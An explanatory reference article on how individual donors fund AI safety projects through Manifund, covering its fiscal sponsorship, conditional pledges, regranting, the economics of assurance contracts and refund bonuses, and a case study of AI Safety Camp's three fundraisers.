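# Crowdfunding and co-funding by individual donors on Manifund

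## What is Manifund, and how can an individual fund an AI safety proposal there?

Manifund is an American charity that runs a website for funding other people's charitable projects. Anyone can post a proposal there, and anyone can publicly pledge money to it by a date the proposer sets. Many of the proposals concern AI safety, meaning research, training and advocacy intended to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Manifund compares this part of its work to Kickstarter, the commercial crowdfunding site, and the mechanics are similar. A proposer names a sum, and donors pay only if enough of them pledge. But unlike Kickstarter backers, who usually get the product, Manifund donors get only the knowledge that the work went ahead, and they may never be able to judge it. They also often pledge alongside people who are spending money that Manifund gave them to spend.

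Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a company whose users bet on questions about the future. Early in 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked Manifold to build a market where investors could buy into small charitable projects competing for later prizes. Austin Chen, a founder of Manifold, brought in Rachel Weinberg to program it. By the end of the year, according to Manifund's review of 2023, the site also accepted open applications and let experts allocate grant budgets. *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, Manifund's application for its own funding, reports a first-year total of 128 projects and about $3.3 million, with one and a half full-time staff. The home page now gives totals of 520 projects and $18 million, across causes including AI, animal welfare and biosecurity.

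### How a charity can pay someone who is not one

Manifund, formally named Manifold for Charity, is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so American taxpayers can deduct gifts to it from their taxable income. They cannot deduct money they give directly to an individual researcher.

Fiscal sponsorship is the usual way round this. NYLPI's *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020), a guide for nonprofits, defines it as a formal arrangement between an existing tax-exempt organisation and a person or group that wants to raise tax-deductible donations for charitable work. The donor gives to the charity, which makes a grant to the person and is responsible for ensuring that the money goes to a charitable purpose. The charity therefore has to keep some control, though how much varies. Northeastern University School of Law (2025) warns projects that some sponsors supervise closely and restrict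 spending, while others allow more autonomy.

Manifund checks every grant before paying it out and can veto one for any reason, though it says it expects to "strongly defer" to the judgement of the experts whose budgets it holds. It rules out political campaigns, and an earlier version of its rules, from March 2025, generally ruled out lobbying too. For-profit companies may qualify after extra checks.

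The arrangement matters most for recipients who would otherwise have to find a sponsor themselves. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* argues that many of the best grants go to things that are not charities, such as travel, a career change, an independent researcher's living costs, or an organisation too young to have registered. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, for instance, received $10,700 through the site to write introductory material on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that some researchers apply to neural networks. Donors face the same problem when they give from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that lets them take the tax deduction when they pay money in and recommend grants later. Most such funds pay only established 501(c)(3) charities. Manifund is one, so the fund can pay Manifund, which signs the agreement with the researcher and wires the money.

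### What a proposal page shows

Posting a proposal on Manifund requires a form and a signature, but no invitation. Proposers provide a description, a funding amount and a deadline, and Manifund accepts any public-benefit project that a 501(c)(3) may lawfully fund. The questions resemble those on an ordinary grant application and cover the project's goals, how the money will be spent, who is on the team, what would most likely cause the project to fail, and what other funding it has.

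In January 2026, for example, Remmelt Ellen was raising money through the proposal *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* for an online programme in which newcomers try out AI safety research in teams. The page showed that nothing had been raised so far, with 41 days left until the closing date of March 6th. It also listed two targets. The minimum funding, $20,000, was the total that pledges had to reach by the closing date before Manifund would collect any of them. The funding goal, $90,000, was the larger sum that the organisers said they could use, and missing it would not cancel any pledges. According to a checklist on the page, the proposer still had to sign the grant agreement, pledges had to reach the minimum, and Manifund had to approve the project before money could move. Because fiscal sponsorship requires the charity's approval, a proposal can reach its minimum and still be waiting for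 a decision.

### Three routes for an individual's money

The button on that page read "Offer to donate". The rest of this reference calls such an offer a pledge. The donor commits a sum now, and Manifund collects it only if the project meets the conditions. Once it does, the page changes. Ellen's page for the previous round, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, was labelled "Active", no longer showed the minimum, and had a button that read "Donate". Giving to an active project is the second route, and it is simpler because the gift no longer depends on what anyone else does.

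The third route is to let a regrantor choose which proposals to fund. Manifund gives each regrantor a budget, usually from larger donors, to grant at their own discretion. The idea came from the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived foundation that, according to Manifund, tried several ways of giving in 2022 and thought this the most promising. Most regrantors work in AI safety, as researchers or heads of organisations, and make grants alongside their jobs. An individual can add to the budget of a regrantor whose judgement she trusts, or pay into a common pool that Manifund uses to recruit new regrantors and give more money to existing ones who have done well. Manifund's *Ways to give* calls this second option general regranting. Either way, donors cannot veto the grants that follow. People with at least $50,000 to give can instead become regrantors with their own money.

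Manifund suggests that donors give directly if they have strong views about which projects are best and the time to check them, or give through a regrantor if they suspect a specialist would choose better. Both kinds of funding go to projects on the same pages, where a regrantor's $5,000 and a stranger's $50 both count towards a project's minimum.

To fund a project by any route, a donor first opens a Manifund account and pays money into it. In an online discussion in about 2024, Austin Chen told a hesitant donor that registering takes under two minutes and that the site accepts credit cards, as well as bank transfers, donor-advised funds and cryptocurrency for larger sums. The donor fairly objected that Manifund required the money up front for a project that might never happen, whereas Kickstarter charges a card only if the project goes ahead. Chen replied that he did not think Manifund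 had considered letting people pledge without funds, and that he would look into it. Under the notice beside the pledge button in January 2026, "your funds" would be returned if the project failed to qualify, which suggests that donors still have to deposit money before pledging.

Money added to a Manifund balance is best treated as already donated. Manifund's published uses for an unspent balance are all charitable: the owner can put it towards another project or a regrantor, or give any part of it to a charity listed on Manifund's *Donate* page, such as GiveWell's fund or The Humane League. None of these uses returns the money to a bank account. The "withdrawal requests" in Manifund's rules are for recipients drawing out grants. Manifund is explicit about money added to a regrantor's budget, which a notice on regrantors' profiles describes as "not withdrawable". Only Americans can claim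 the tax deduction.

Manifund's pages are unclear about whether it charges a fee on donations made directly to a proposal. As of March 2026, the questions and answers in *Ways to give* describe a 5% cut of all donations, and justify it as a way for staff to learn whether donors find the service worth its cost. Yet the list of options on the same page gives a fee of "up to 5%" for general regranting and mentions none for money that donors allocate themselves. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* likewise asks for 5% from people who fund the regranting programme. A donor who puts $1,000 into the common pool should therefore expect up to $50 of it to cover Manifund's costs. The fee on $1,000 pledged directly to a proposal could be $50 or nothing, so a donor who minds the difference would need to ask Manifund.

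### What everyone can see

A proposal page lists pledges and gifts with the donor's account name and the amount, above a public comment thread. Manifund has a stricter rule for regrantors, publishing their identity, the recipient's identity, the size of the grant and a written explanation. Manifund says this lets outsiders respond, holds regrantors accountable for their choices and builds a track record.

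The explanations can be candid. Ryan Kidd, a regrantor who co-directs MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, paid $5,000 for two months of office space in Sydney. He wrote that local talent was strong and the rent very cheap, but also that Sydney might not have enough good people or new organisations to fill an office of that size, and that he knew of no dedicated AI safety group at the university next door. He also disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to the organisation asking for the money. His profile lists his comments on other proposals and the total of his outstanding pledges, which was $34,500 in a copy from April 2025. Later donors could read all of this before deciding.

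Manifund allows some anonymity. An account requires only an email address, so donors can pledge without using their legal names; one developer whose forecasting tool Kidd supported goes by "wasabipesto". Proposers have less freedom to remain anonymous. When someone tried to raise money without giving a name, Chen replied in the comments on Manifund's *Catalyzing UHNW Donors* that Manifund strongly prefers public grants and supports anonymous ones only in special circumstances. The large donors who fund the regrantors are the most anonymous. Manifund launched its first regranting round with $1.5 million from a donor it did not name, so readers could see which regrantor backed a project but not whose money it was.

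Some grants, such as one for a researcher's medical costs, should not be public. Manifund has advised regrantors to send such cases to other funders. The first on its list was the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed.

### Why AI safety projects ask the public

Most research groups would rather have one large grant than ask strangers for money in public, which is slow and a little exposing. Several lost their grants in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the Future Fund, which depended on its founders' fortunes, collapsed too. The bankruptcy also affected grants that had already been paid out. AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 of its FTX grants in case the bankruptcy estate claimed them back.

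Individual donors had few institutions to help them choose what to support. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away a share of their income, runs a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks and allocates it on the advice of vetted evaluators. Since 2023, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, those evaluators have been the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund of the advisory group Longview Philanthropy, and both funds are closing.

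The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had made grants since 2017 and specialised in small, early-stage projects, many of them by individuals. It belonged to EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism. EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* on 11 August 2026, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The fund no longer takes applications or donations. About $2.8 million of its remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million was to seed a successor.

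One reason was that the fund's managers had other work they thought more valuable. Lack of money was not a reason. The announcement also expressed doubt that full-time grantmaking gives people the deep knowledge of a field that good grants require. It described legal friction too, because the grants it considered most exciting were often to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy, and these took a disproportionate amount of time and created risk for the parent charity. Manifund's sponsorship is useful for these same kinds of recipients, but Manifund is also a 501(c)(3) and is bound by the same law.

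Institutions still fund AI safety. According to the announcement, several grantmakers have set up large AI safety programmes since 2017. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened on the day the old fund closed. Part of the leftover money will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform for coordinating funders, which is expected to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round. But donors have lost a fund with a nine-year record they could consult. EA Funds chose a new name for the successor because the old fund's reputation rested on particular people's judgement, and the new team has yet to earn a reputation of its own.

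Requests on Manifund can also be small. Neuronpedia, a tool researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic now use to inspect the insides of neural networks, started there with a request for $2,500, whereas EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives $10,000 to $150,000 as the typical range for its grants.

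## What happens to a pledge if a proposal misses its minimum?

If the pledges to a proposal total less than its minimum on the closing date, Manifund returns every pledge in full and the proposer gets nothing. Economists call this an assurance contract, an agreement to contribute only if total contributions reach a set level. They have modelled these contracts since the 1980s, and their results help explain when a pledge makes a difference and what a proposer should ask for.

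### From posting to payment

When someone posts a proposal, with its minimum, goal and closing date, the grant agreement appears on the page for them to sign. Signing it does not oblige Manifund to pay. Under Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, as of July 2026, the recipient accepts that the charity "has not yet decided to give this grant" and may refuse it if the project does not fit the charity's mission.

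In January 2026 the notice on Ellen's proposal for the 12th AI Safety Camp read, "You're pledging to donate if the project hits its minimum goal and gets approved." The "minimum goal" was the proposal's minimum funding of $20,000. If pledges had totaled $19,000 when the proposal closed on March 6th, Manifund would have returned all of them. If they had totaled $21,000, Manifund would have collected all of them, provided that Ellen had signed the agreement and Manifund had approved the project.

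The proposer may receive slightly less than donors paid, because the agreement allows bank and currency charges to be deducted from the grant. A proposer abroad who needs a full $20,000 can set a slightly higher minimum to cover these charges.

The rule seems to have changed little since Manifund's early experiments with impact certificates, which are shares in any prize money a project later wins. According to Manifund's account of its funding experiments, investors could at first buy certificates immediately. For a round with Astral Codex Ten, Manifund switched to offers that went through only if they covered the founder's minimum costs by a set date. The same condition applies to donors' pledges, although donors receive no shares, unlike bidders in Manifund's auctions. Manifund's public data feed still lists "bids" on each project separately from completed transactions. The 2026 notice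 is clearer than an older one because it names the conditions. The older notice described a pledge as an offer "on the condition that it eventually becomes active", which left at least one donor unsure what would make a project active.

Closing dates can be extended. In a comment on the 11th camp's page, Ellen recalled that during the previous fundraiser the organisers had asked Manifund staff for two more weeks so that the project would not fail. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Update* warned that auctions due to close on March 8th might stay open until March 12th because the organisers were running late. An extension can give a project that is a few thousand dollars short time to reach its minimum. It also ties up early donors' money for longer and gives anyone who expects it less reason to pledge by the advertised date.

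### Where the money goes back to

Kickstarter backers can cancel a pledge at any time before the campaign ends (*Why is funding all or nothing*). On Manifund, a returned pledge goes back to the donor's balance, so the money must still eventually go to charity.

One donor asked about this before pledging to EA Philippines, a community group that was raising money on the site. If the proposal missed its minimum, the money would be stuck on Manifund, and the donor's second choice might not be there. The donor asked whether Manifund could instead pass the money on to one of two named charities. Manifund replied that it could in principle forward money to any 501(c)(3), but preferred to do so only for larger sums because of the work involved. It added that the problem would probably not arise, because EA Philippines had set its minimum at $500 and Manifund was about 95% confident that the group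 would reach it.

Manifund's *Donate* page lists a few outside charities, which partly solves the problem. Few people seem to have used the page. An undated copy of the list shows $650 raised for GiveWell's fund and about $1,370 for The Humane League.

The promise of a refund ends when Manifund collects the money, so it doesn't protect donors if a funded project goes badly. If the project stops halfway, the grant agreement requires the recipient to return any unspent money to Manifund, which can also reclaim unspent money if it thinks progress has been unsatisfactory. The agreement doesn't require Manifund to pass that money on to the donors.

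### Why a conditional pledge is easier to make

AI safety research is what economists call a public good. If it works, people who paid nothing for it benefit as much as people who did. Economists usually predict that voluntary donors will provide too little of it, because each would rather leave the cost to the others. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, showed that a simple rule could avoid this in theory. In their example, a group of neighbours want a streetlight, and each offers as much as they like. If the offers cover the cost, the streetlight is installed. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back.

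To apply this to Manifund, let T be the minimum, S the total everyone else has pledged, and c one donor's pledge. Her pledge is decisive when S is below T and S + c is at least T. Let v be the most she would pay to see the project happen. If the pledges reach T, she is better off by v − c, and if they don't, she gets c back and gains nothing. A donor who gives away a fixed sum every year can think of c as the good the same money would do at her next-best charity.

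Suppose five donors are considering a project with a $20,000 minimum, and each values it at $6,000. Together they value it at $30,000, so it is worth funding. Each is thinking of pledging $4,000.

| The other four have pledged | Result if she pledges $4,000 | Result if she pledges nothing |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | Project fails, refund: $0 | Project fails: $0 |
| $16,000 | Project succeeds: $2,000 gain | Project fails: $0 |
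| $20,000 | Project succeeds: $2,000 gain | Project succeeds anyway: $6,000 gain |

Her pledge is decisive only when the others have pledged $16,000. If each of the five donors pledges $4,000, every pledge is decisive. Anyone who pulled out would stop the project from being funded and lose $2,000 of benefit, and anyone who pledged more would pay extra for the same result. Economists call this an equilibrium, since nobody can do better by changing their own pledge while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium can also have unequal pledges, such as $6,000, $5,000, $4,000, $3,000 and $2,000, which add up to the same $20,000.

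There is also an equilibrium in which nobody pledges. If four of the five donors pledge nothing, the fifth could fund the project only by paying $20,000 for something she values at $6,000. Any smaller pledge would be returned to her. The group can also get stuck partway. If three donors have pledged $4,000 each and the other two have pledged nothing, the project is $8,000 short, and nobody is willing to fill that gap alone. Once the gap is below $6,000, a donor who has not yet pledged gains by closing it.

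Bagnoli and Lipman argue that sensible people would avoid these failures. In one of their examples, a light costs $1 and two neighbours each value it at 60 cents. Neither has any reason to offer 60 cents or more, so each can work out that if she offers less than 40 cents, the total will fall short of $1, and that she loses nothing by raising her offer. Both neighbours raise their offers until they can afford the light. The general proof uses the same idea and also assumes that people allow for a small chance that others will make mistakes.

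The neighbours can reason like this because each knows what the light is worth to the other. Bagnoli and Lipman admit that this is a very strong assumption, and that without it people may offer too little, because each will accept a higher risk of failure in order to pay less. On Manifund, donors can see what others have pledged but have to guess how much more those others would give.

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) is less hopeful about the plain refund rule. He imagines a town that must build a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. Some residents might stay home because they hope others will do the work. Others would help but fear that too few people will come and the town will flood despite their work. If the mayor promises to start only when enough people have turned up, nobody has to fear wasting their effort, but staying home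 is still tempting. The mayor could remove that temptation by refusing to start unless everyone came, but then a single absence would stop the work.

Tabarrok points out that pessimism can also be self-fulfilling, especially if agreeing to help takes a little effort, like the walk to the town hall. Manifund's donors have to open an account, deposit money and accept credit instead of cash if the proposal misses its minimum. Suppose one of the five donors thinks a dollar of credit is worth only 90 cents to her. A returned pledge of $4,000 costs her $400, compared with a gain of $2,000 if her pledge completes the funding. If she is sure the project cannot be funded without her, she should pledge only if she thinks its chance of being funded with her pledge is above one in six. With a full cash refund, any chance would be enough.

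Some donors also use the condition to protect themselves when they know little about a project. Austin Chen wrote on the 11th camp's page that he was confused about why other donors were not excited to fund it. A donor called Jason replied that this was a major uncertainty for him too. He explained that his $500 offer would take effect only if others together offered about 30 times as much, and in that case their lack of interest would worry him less. He may have been right, though that depends on how much the others knew.

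### Above the minimum

Once pledges have passed the minimum, the refund no longer gives anyone a reason to add to them. Each dollar a donor then gives or withholds changes the project's budget by one dollar, as in ordinary giving. *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), by Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, gives a general model of such giving. Bagnoli and Lipman note that models of this kind typically predict that too little of the good will be provided.

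For example, suppose that after the minimum is met, another $1,000 would improve the project by an amount that each of the five donors values at $300. The improvement is worth $1,500 to the group and costs $1,000, so they ought to pay for it. But none of them would pay $1,000 alone for a benefit of $300, and no rule now makes one person's gift depend on the others'. The theory predicts only that each donor has one less reason to give. She may still give because she cares about people outside the group or enjoys giving.

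Bagnoli and Lipman looked at this problem too, by letting the neighbours build more than one light. In a version of their example with the figures multiplied by 100, two neighbours each value the first light at $100 and the second at $70. One light costs $100 and two cost $230, so both are worth building. But if the neighbours offer $230 between them, at least one has offered $115 or more. She can withdraw $100, and the remaining $130 will still pay for the first light. She saves $100 and loses a second light worth $70 to her. Bagnoli and Lipman propose collecting in rounds, one light at a time, with refunds whenever a round falls short.

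The 11th AI Safety Camp had a budget with steps much like these. Its page explained what different totals would pay for:

- $15,000 would let the organisers support 10 projects, without running a full camp.
- $40,000 would pay for a full camp with 25 projects.
- $70,000 would add a third organiser and bring the number to 35.
- $300,000 would cover stipends for participants in 40 projects.

The minimum was $15,000, so donors would have been refunded only if the fundraiser fell short of the first step. A donor who wanted to fund only a full camp could not make that a condition. If the fundraiser had closed at $20,000, Manifund would have collected that donor's money for 10 projects and no camp. A proposer could imitate Bagnoli and Lipman's rounds by posting each stage as a separate proposal, but would then have to run several fundraisers.

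### Paying donors when a project fails

To address the equilibrium in which nobody pledges, Tabarrok proposed that if a project misses its target, people who pledged get their money back plus a bonus. His Marginal Revolution blog post *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) describes this as a Kickstarter contract with refund bonuses.

Suppose that someone promoting the five donors' project asks each of them for $4,000, needs all five to sign, and promises $200 to each donor who signed if anyone refuses. A donor who signs gains $2,000 if the other four sign and $200 if any of them refuses. She gains nothing by refusing in either case, so she should sign, whatever she expects the others to do. The same is true of all five, so the project succeeds and the promoter never pays the bonus.

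The argument is weaker if the promoter needs only some of the people to sign, or does not know how much they value the project. In one of Tabarrok's examples, the values of a large group are spread evenly from zero upwards, and the most profitable contract succeeds only half the time, even though the good costs nothing to produce. A charity is not trying to maximise profit and could offer signers better terms, but it would also be uncertain how much people will pay.

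*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) tested the idea in a laboratory, with bonuses proportional to each person's offer. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) used a setup closer to real crowdfunding. The researchers put students at Purdue University into groups of ten and gave each student a private value for a project, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars. The project needed 300. For two minutes, the students could pledge as often as they liked while they watched the total rise. Even the least valuable project was worth 469 to its group, so every project was worth funding.

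With refunds alone, as on Manifund, the groups funded 74 of 170 projects (43.5%). A 20% bonus on all pledges raised the success rate to 60.5%, and a 20% bonus on only the pledges made in the first minute raised it to 67.0%. The difference between the two bonuses could easily be due to chance, but rewarding only early pledges cost less.

Many of the failures without bonuses looked like the stuck groups in the theory. Unsuccessful projects fell an average of 86 short of the 300 they needed, compared with 29 when all pledges earned a bonus. In 59 of the 170 campaigns, the total never got close enough for one student to profit by closing the gap. In at least 37 others, it got that close but the project still failed, presumably because the students were waiting for one another.

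The 43.5% figure is a poor guide to how many Manifund proposals will fail. The students knew exactly what each project was worth to them, could not withdraw a pledge, and had two minutes. Manifund donors have weeks, can question the proposer, and often have only a vague idea of what the work is worth. The comparison between rules is more useful because the groups otherwise faced similar conditions. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok still relies on laboratory experiments to support his claim that bonuses work.

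Manifund does not appear to have tried a refund bonus. Its account of its experiments covers regranting, impact certificates and the auctions, and the 12th camp's notice offered only a return of funds. A bonus would need a sponsor. At the laboratory's rate of 20%, if a fundraiser just missed a $20,000 minimum, the sponsor would pay nearly $4,000 for a project that never happened. Paying the bonus as Manifund credit might at least keep the money charitable. According to another paper by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, the offer of a bonus may also be a sign of a strong project, because entrepreneurs with strong projects are less likely to have to pay it and so are more willing to offer it. An experiment supported this, though for investors rather than charitable donors.

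The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, sponsored the 12th camp in a different way, promising to match donations dollar for dollar until March 31st, 2026, up to $90,000. Matching adds money to a donation if the fundraiser succeeds, but a returned pledge earns no match. It therefore gives no extra incentive to donors who expect the fundraiser to fail, who are the ones a refund bonus would persuade.

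### Choosing the minimum and the goal

A sensible minimum is the smallest sum that would pay for something worth doing, after counting money from elsewhere. The 11th camp's minimum was only $15,000, but the organisers had about $21,000 left from earlier camps, so reaching it would have given each of the two organisers $18,000. They said this would free them from having to find other jobs in 2025, so that they could resume full camps when grants became easier to get. Donors had reason to object to the low minimum if they cared only about the full camp, but not if they thought keeping the organisers available was worthwhile.

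A higher minimum would have protected that donor, but it could also have made the fundraiser fail. The page later showed $45,115 raised. If the organisers had set the minimum at $70,000, enough to fund a third organiser, and donors had pledged the same amounts, every pledge would have been returned. But with more money still needed, more donors would have found that their pledges were decisive, and some might have given more. One fundraiser is not enough evidence to tell which effect is larger.

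*Choice of Design in Crowdfunding* (2023) offers some theoretical support for a minimum below the goal. It compares campaigns that must reach their whole goal, campaigns that keep whatever they raise, and campaigns on Seed&Spark, a crowdfunding site where a campaign succeeds if it raises a minimum fraction of its goal. The minimum fraction can do better than either alternative. The model is about entrepreneurs who hope to sell a product in shops later, so it applies only loosely to charity. Manifund also lets proposers choose the fraction, which was 5% for the 11th camp and 22% for the 12th.

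The matching money helps explain the 12th camp's figures. With it, the $90,000 goal would have become $180,000, the top of the budget on the page, which included money for longer-term planning and perhaps another organiser. The $20,000 minimum would have become $40,000, less than a third of the organisers' upper estimate of $126,000 for basic costs. Most of the money for a normal year therefore had to be raised above the minimum, where donors no longer had the the prospect of a refund to encourage them and could hope that somebody else would pay.

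Missing the funding goal cancels nothing, so in theory the goal should matter much less than the minimum, but donors see it and it may affect how useful they feel. In an online discussion of the camp's money troubles, one commenter suspected that the 11th camp's $300,000 goal discouraged people by making their donations seem too small to matter, and that they could easily overlook the $15,000 minimum. That seems plausible. A $100 gift was 1/3,000 of the goal but 1/150 of the minimum, and about $230,000 of the goal was for stipends, which the camp could run without. An organiser replied to another of the commenter's suggestions, asking for more evidence before restructuring the camp, but did not address the point about the goal. The 12th camp's goal was much lower, at $90,000, but that was also the most that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match, so the lower goal does not show that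 the organisers had come to agree with the commenter.

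## What happened in AI Safety Camp's three public fundraises?

AI Safety Camp has raised money on Manifund for three editions in a row, and passed its minimum each time. By late 2026, Ellen's Manifund profile listed 65 gifts to the camp, totaling $153,938. Most were small, but five large gifts made up two thirds of the money, and two people gave four of those five.

### An online camp with no money for salaries

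The camp runs online for about three months. According to *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, people with an idea and some research experience apply to lead a project. Successful applicants get help with the plan, choose a team from those who apply to join, and guide its work. Team members can fit this around a degree or a job. The January to April 2026 edition asked them for 10 hours a week, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*.

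AI Safety Camp has no venue or flights to pay for, so it spends nearly all its money on pay for the organisers and stipends for participants. By late 2023, it had run eight editions with 251 participants. According to Manifund's *10th edition of AI Safety Camp*, the FTX collapse had forced the organisers to freeze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and Ellen and Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, ran the ninth edition as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it was only for stipends, so they had no money for pay. Established funders were unenthusiastic about paying for another edition, so the organisers asked the public for donations.

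### The gifts in figures

Ellen's profile gives the project, amount and approximate age of each gift, but no donors' names. The entries are consistent with his balance, since gifts minus withdrawals come to exactly $13,021. In the table below, the organisers set the minimums, and all other figures are calculated from the individual entries.

| | 10th edition | 11th edition | 12th edition | All three |
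|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum funding | $28,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | |
| Total given | $68,463 | $45,185 | $40,290 | $153,938 |
| Number of gifts | 35 | 25 | 5 | 65 |
| Median gift | $250 | $100 | $90 | $100 |
| Gifts under $1,000 | 19 ($1,821) | 19 ($2,165) | 4 ($290) | 42 ($4,276) |
| Gifts of $1,000 to $5,000 | 14 ($36,642) | 4 ($11,000) | none | 18 ($47,642) |
| Gifts above $5,000 | 2 ($30,000) | 2 ($32,020) | 1 ($40,000) | 5 ($102,020) |

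Small gifts made up 42 of the 65 gifts and about 3% of the money. The 10th and 11th editions received the same number of them. Mid-sized gifts, from $1,000 to $5,000, declined much more. They supplied over half of the 10th edition's money and a quarter of the 11th's, and the 12th received none.

The editions in the table overlap slightly because Manifund leaves a project's page open after it is funded. The 11th edition's page received $70 after the 12th edition's page went up. Older pages have also had more time to collect occasional donations, but these are too small to explain the trend.

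The same records suggest that Manifund did not take a 5% fee from these gifts to a named project, though it may charge other donors a fee or ask them to add one. Alexander Mont, one of the large donors, deposited $12,020 for the 11th edition, and the camp's account received $12,020. Ellen's withdrawals show no deduction either.

### The 10th edition, 2023–24

The organisers published two budgets for the 10th edition. The cheaper one was $58,000, which covered $2,000 of software and $7,000 a month for each of two organisers for four months. The organisers would do the minimum to start the programme and give the teams no continuous support after that. The normal budget was $313,000. It would pay three organisers for six months and provide $185,000 for stipends, at $1,500 for each of about 40 research leads and $1,000 for each of about 125 team members. If donations fell between the two amounts,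 the organisers would run something in between.

The minimum was $28,000, less than half of the cheap budget. The organisers thought this might pay for two and a half months of getting research leads started, after which the leads would handle the rest. At one point, five donors had offered about $7,000 in total on Manifund, which they would get back unless the camp raised another $21,000. The organisers said they had no savings left to run another edition unpaid, and that the camp would probably end if they had to move on. Manifund agreed to extend this fundraiser by two weeks.

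The pledges passed the minimum only because of large gifts. Ellen's first withdrawal, of $48,257, matches the sum of the first 17 gifts to the dollar. Two of those gifts were for $15,000 each. The other 15 came to $18,257, nearly $10,000 short of the minimum, so either large gift alone would have covered the gap.

One was Mont, who wrote that the camp seemed a great way to keep people coming into AI safety for relatively little money. He then gave another $10 "to get it over the line", though it's unclear which line he meant. The ledger probably lists these first gifts in reverse order, since its oldest entry is for $15,000 even though the first five donors had offered only about $7,000. In that case, a $15,000 gift took the total to $32,997 and a $10 gift took it to $33,007. If both gifts were Mont's, the fundraise was already well past its minimum and he was rounding the total up past $33,000.

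The other $15,000 donor remains unidentified. It might have been an individual, or a regrantor spending a budget from Manifund.

When Austin Chen approved the grant for Manifund, he praised the organisers for drawing in many members of the effective altruism community instead of relying on one large donation from an established funder. The camp did have many donors, but the two largest gifts made up 62% of the money from those first 17 gifts. It therefore depended on a couple of individuals, or perhaps one individual and a regrantor, instead of an institution.

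More donations came in once the project was active. Ellen thanked donors for getting the camp "out of a pickle" and said the organisers had found funds for their back pay and for the 10th edition's salaries. They also had some money for stipends for people in low-income countries, and for a trial organiser to help evaluate the growing number of proposals. The page had raised about $65,500 by the time the next fundraiser opened. It later received another $2,980, including $2,600 from Anton Makiievskyi, who then commented that he had meant to give to the 11th edition.

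The 10th edition went ahead with 32 projects, for which the camp had received 405 applications. In his final report on Manifund, Ellen put the cost at $189,000:

- $110,000 for three organisers' salaries
- $76,000 for stipends, to research leads and people on low incomes
- $2,000 to reimburse teams
- $1,000 for software

The Manifund gifts could have covered at most 36% of this. According to Ellen, in the year before the next fundraiser the camp also received $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from individual grantors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The remaining $86,000 or so must have come from money the camp already had or from grants he did not list. The final report doesn't show which, because it breaks down only the spending and not the income.

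The roughly $68,000 raised on Manifund paid for perhaps a third of the camp, though a donor who looked only at the Manifund page could easily have concluded that it paid for all of it. The gifts may have mattered more for their timing, because they reached two organisers who had been working unpaid and gave them time to prepare while they looked for the rest of the money.

### The 11th edition, 2024–25

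The following winter, the organisers set a lower minimum of $15,000, but a full camp would need $40,000. Together with leftover money, that would pay Ellen and his co-organiser Robert Kralisch $30,500 each. Linsefors was taking a break from organising, and raising $70,000 would pay for her replacement.

The organisers were lukewarm about the stipends in their $300,000 goal. One calculated that stipends made up 76% of the fully funded budget, and agreed with a reader that they probably contributed not much more than 20% of the value, so stipends were the last priority. If donations covered only some of them, the organisers would pay research leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else.

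Donations came in slowly. When the fundraiser had raised about $6,000, the organisers warned that it would end on February 1st if it had not reached the $15,000 minimum, and that they might then move on to other work. The first 17 donations in the ledger totalled $7,980, a little over half of that minimum.

Mont then gave $12,020, which brought the total to exactly $20,000. The next gift, from Makiievskyi according to Manifund's records, was $20,000 and brought the total to exactly $40,000.

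These were surely deliberate. Mont had deposited exactly $12,020, so he had chosen that amount before he sent the money. The fundraise was $7,020 short of its minimum, so his pledge closed the gap and added $5,000. The pledge was decisive in the sense used earlier, though other donors might have filled the gap if he hadn't.

Makiievskyi's gift is harder to explain with the theory, because Mont had already taken the project past its minimum. But the organisers had said what $40,000 would buy, and Makiievskyi could afford to give the remaining $20,000 himself, without an agreement with other donors. To someone giving $100, closing the same gap would have looked hopeless unless many others gave too.

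All of this is inferred from the amounts, because neither man explained his gift in a comment on the 11th edition's page. They may have discussed their gifts privately with the organisers, who had said they were open to letting donors of more than $15,000 choose what to fund.

AI Safety Camp did not raise the further $30,000 it needed to pay for a third organiser. Six later gifts added $5,185, $5,000 of it from Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher who had taken part in the sixth camp and already given $500.

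The camp ran in early 2026 with 27 projects, according to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker. That is close to the 25 the organisers had promised for $40,000. The result doesn't clearly show whether $40,000 would have been enough, because by then the Survival and Flourishing Fund had also offered them much more money.

### The 12th edition, 2026, and the matching money

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, financed the 2025 grant round in which the fund made its offer. Twelve evaluators, in three panels, estimated how useful extra money would be to each applicant, and software combined their estimates into recommended grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $200,000 for the camp. The camp could claim $110,000 of this only by raising money from other people.

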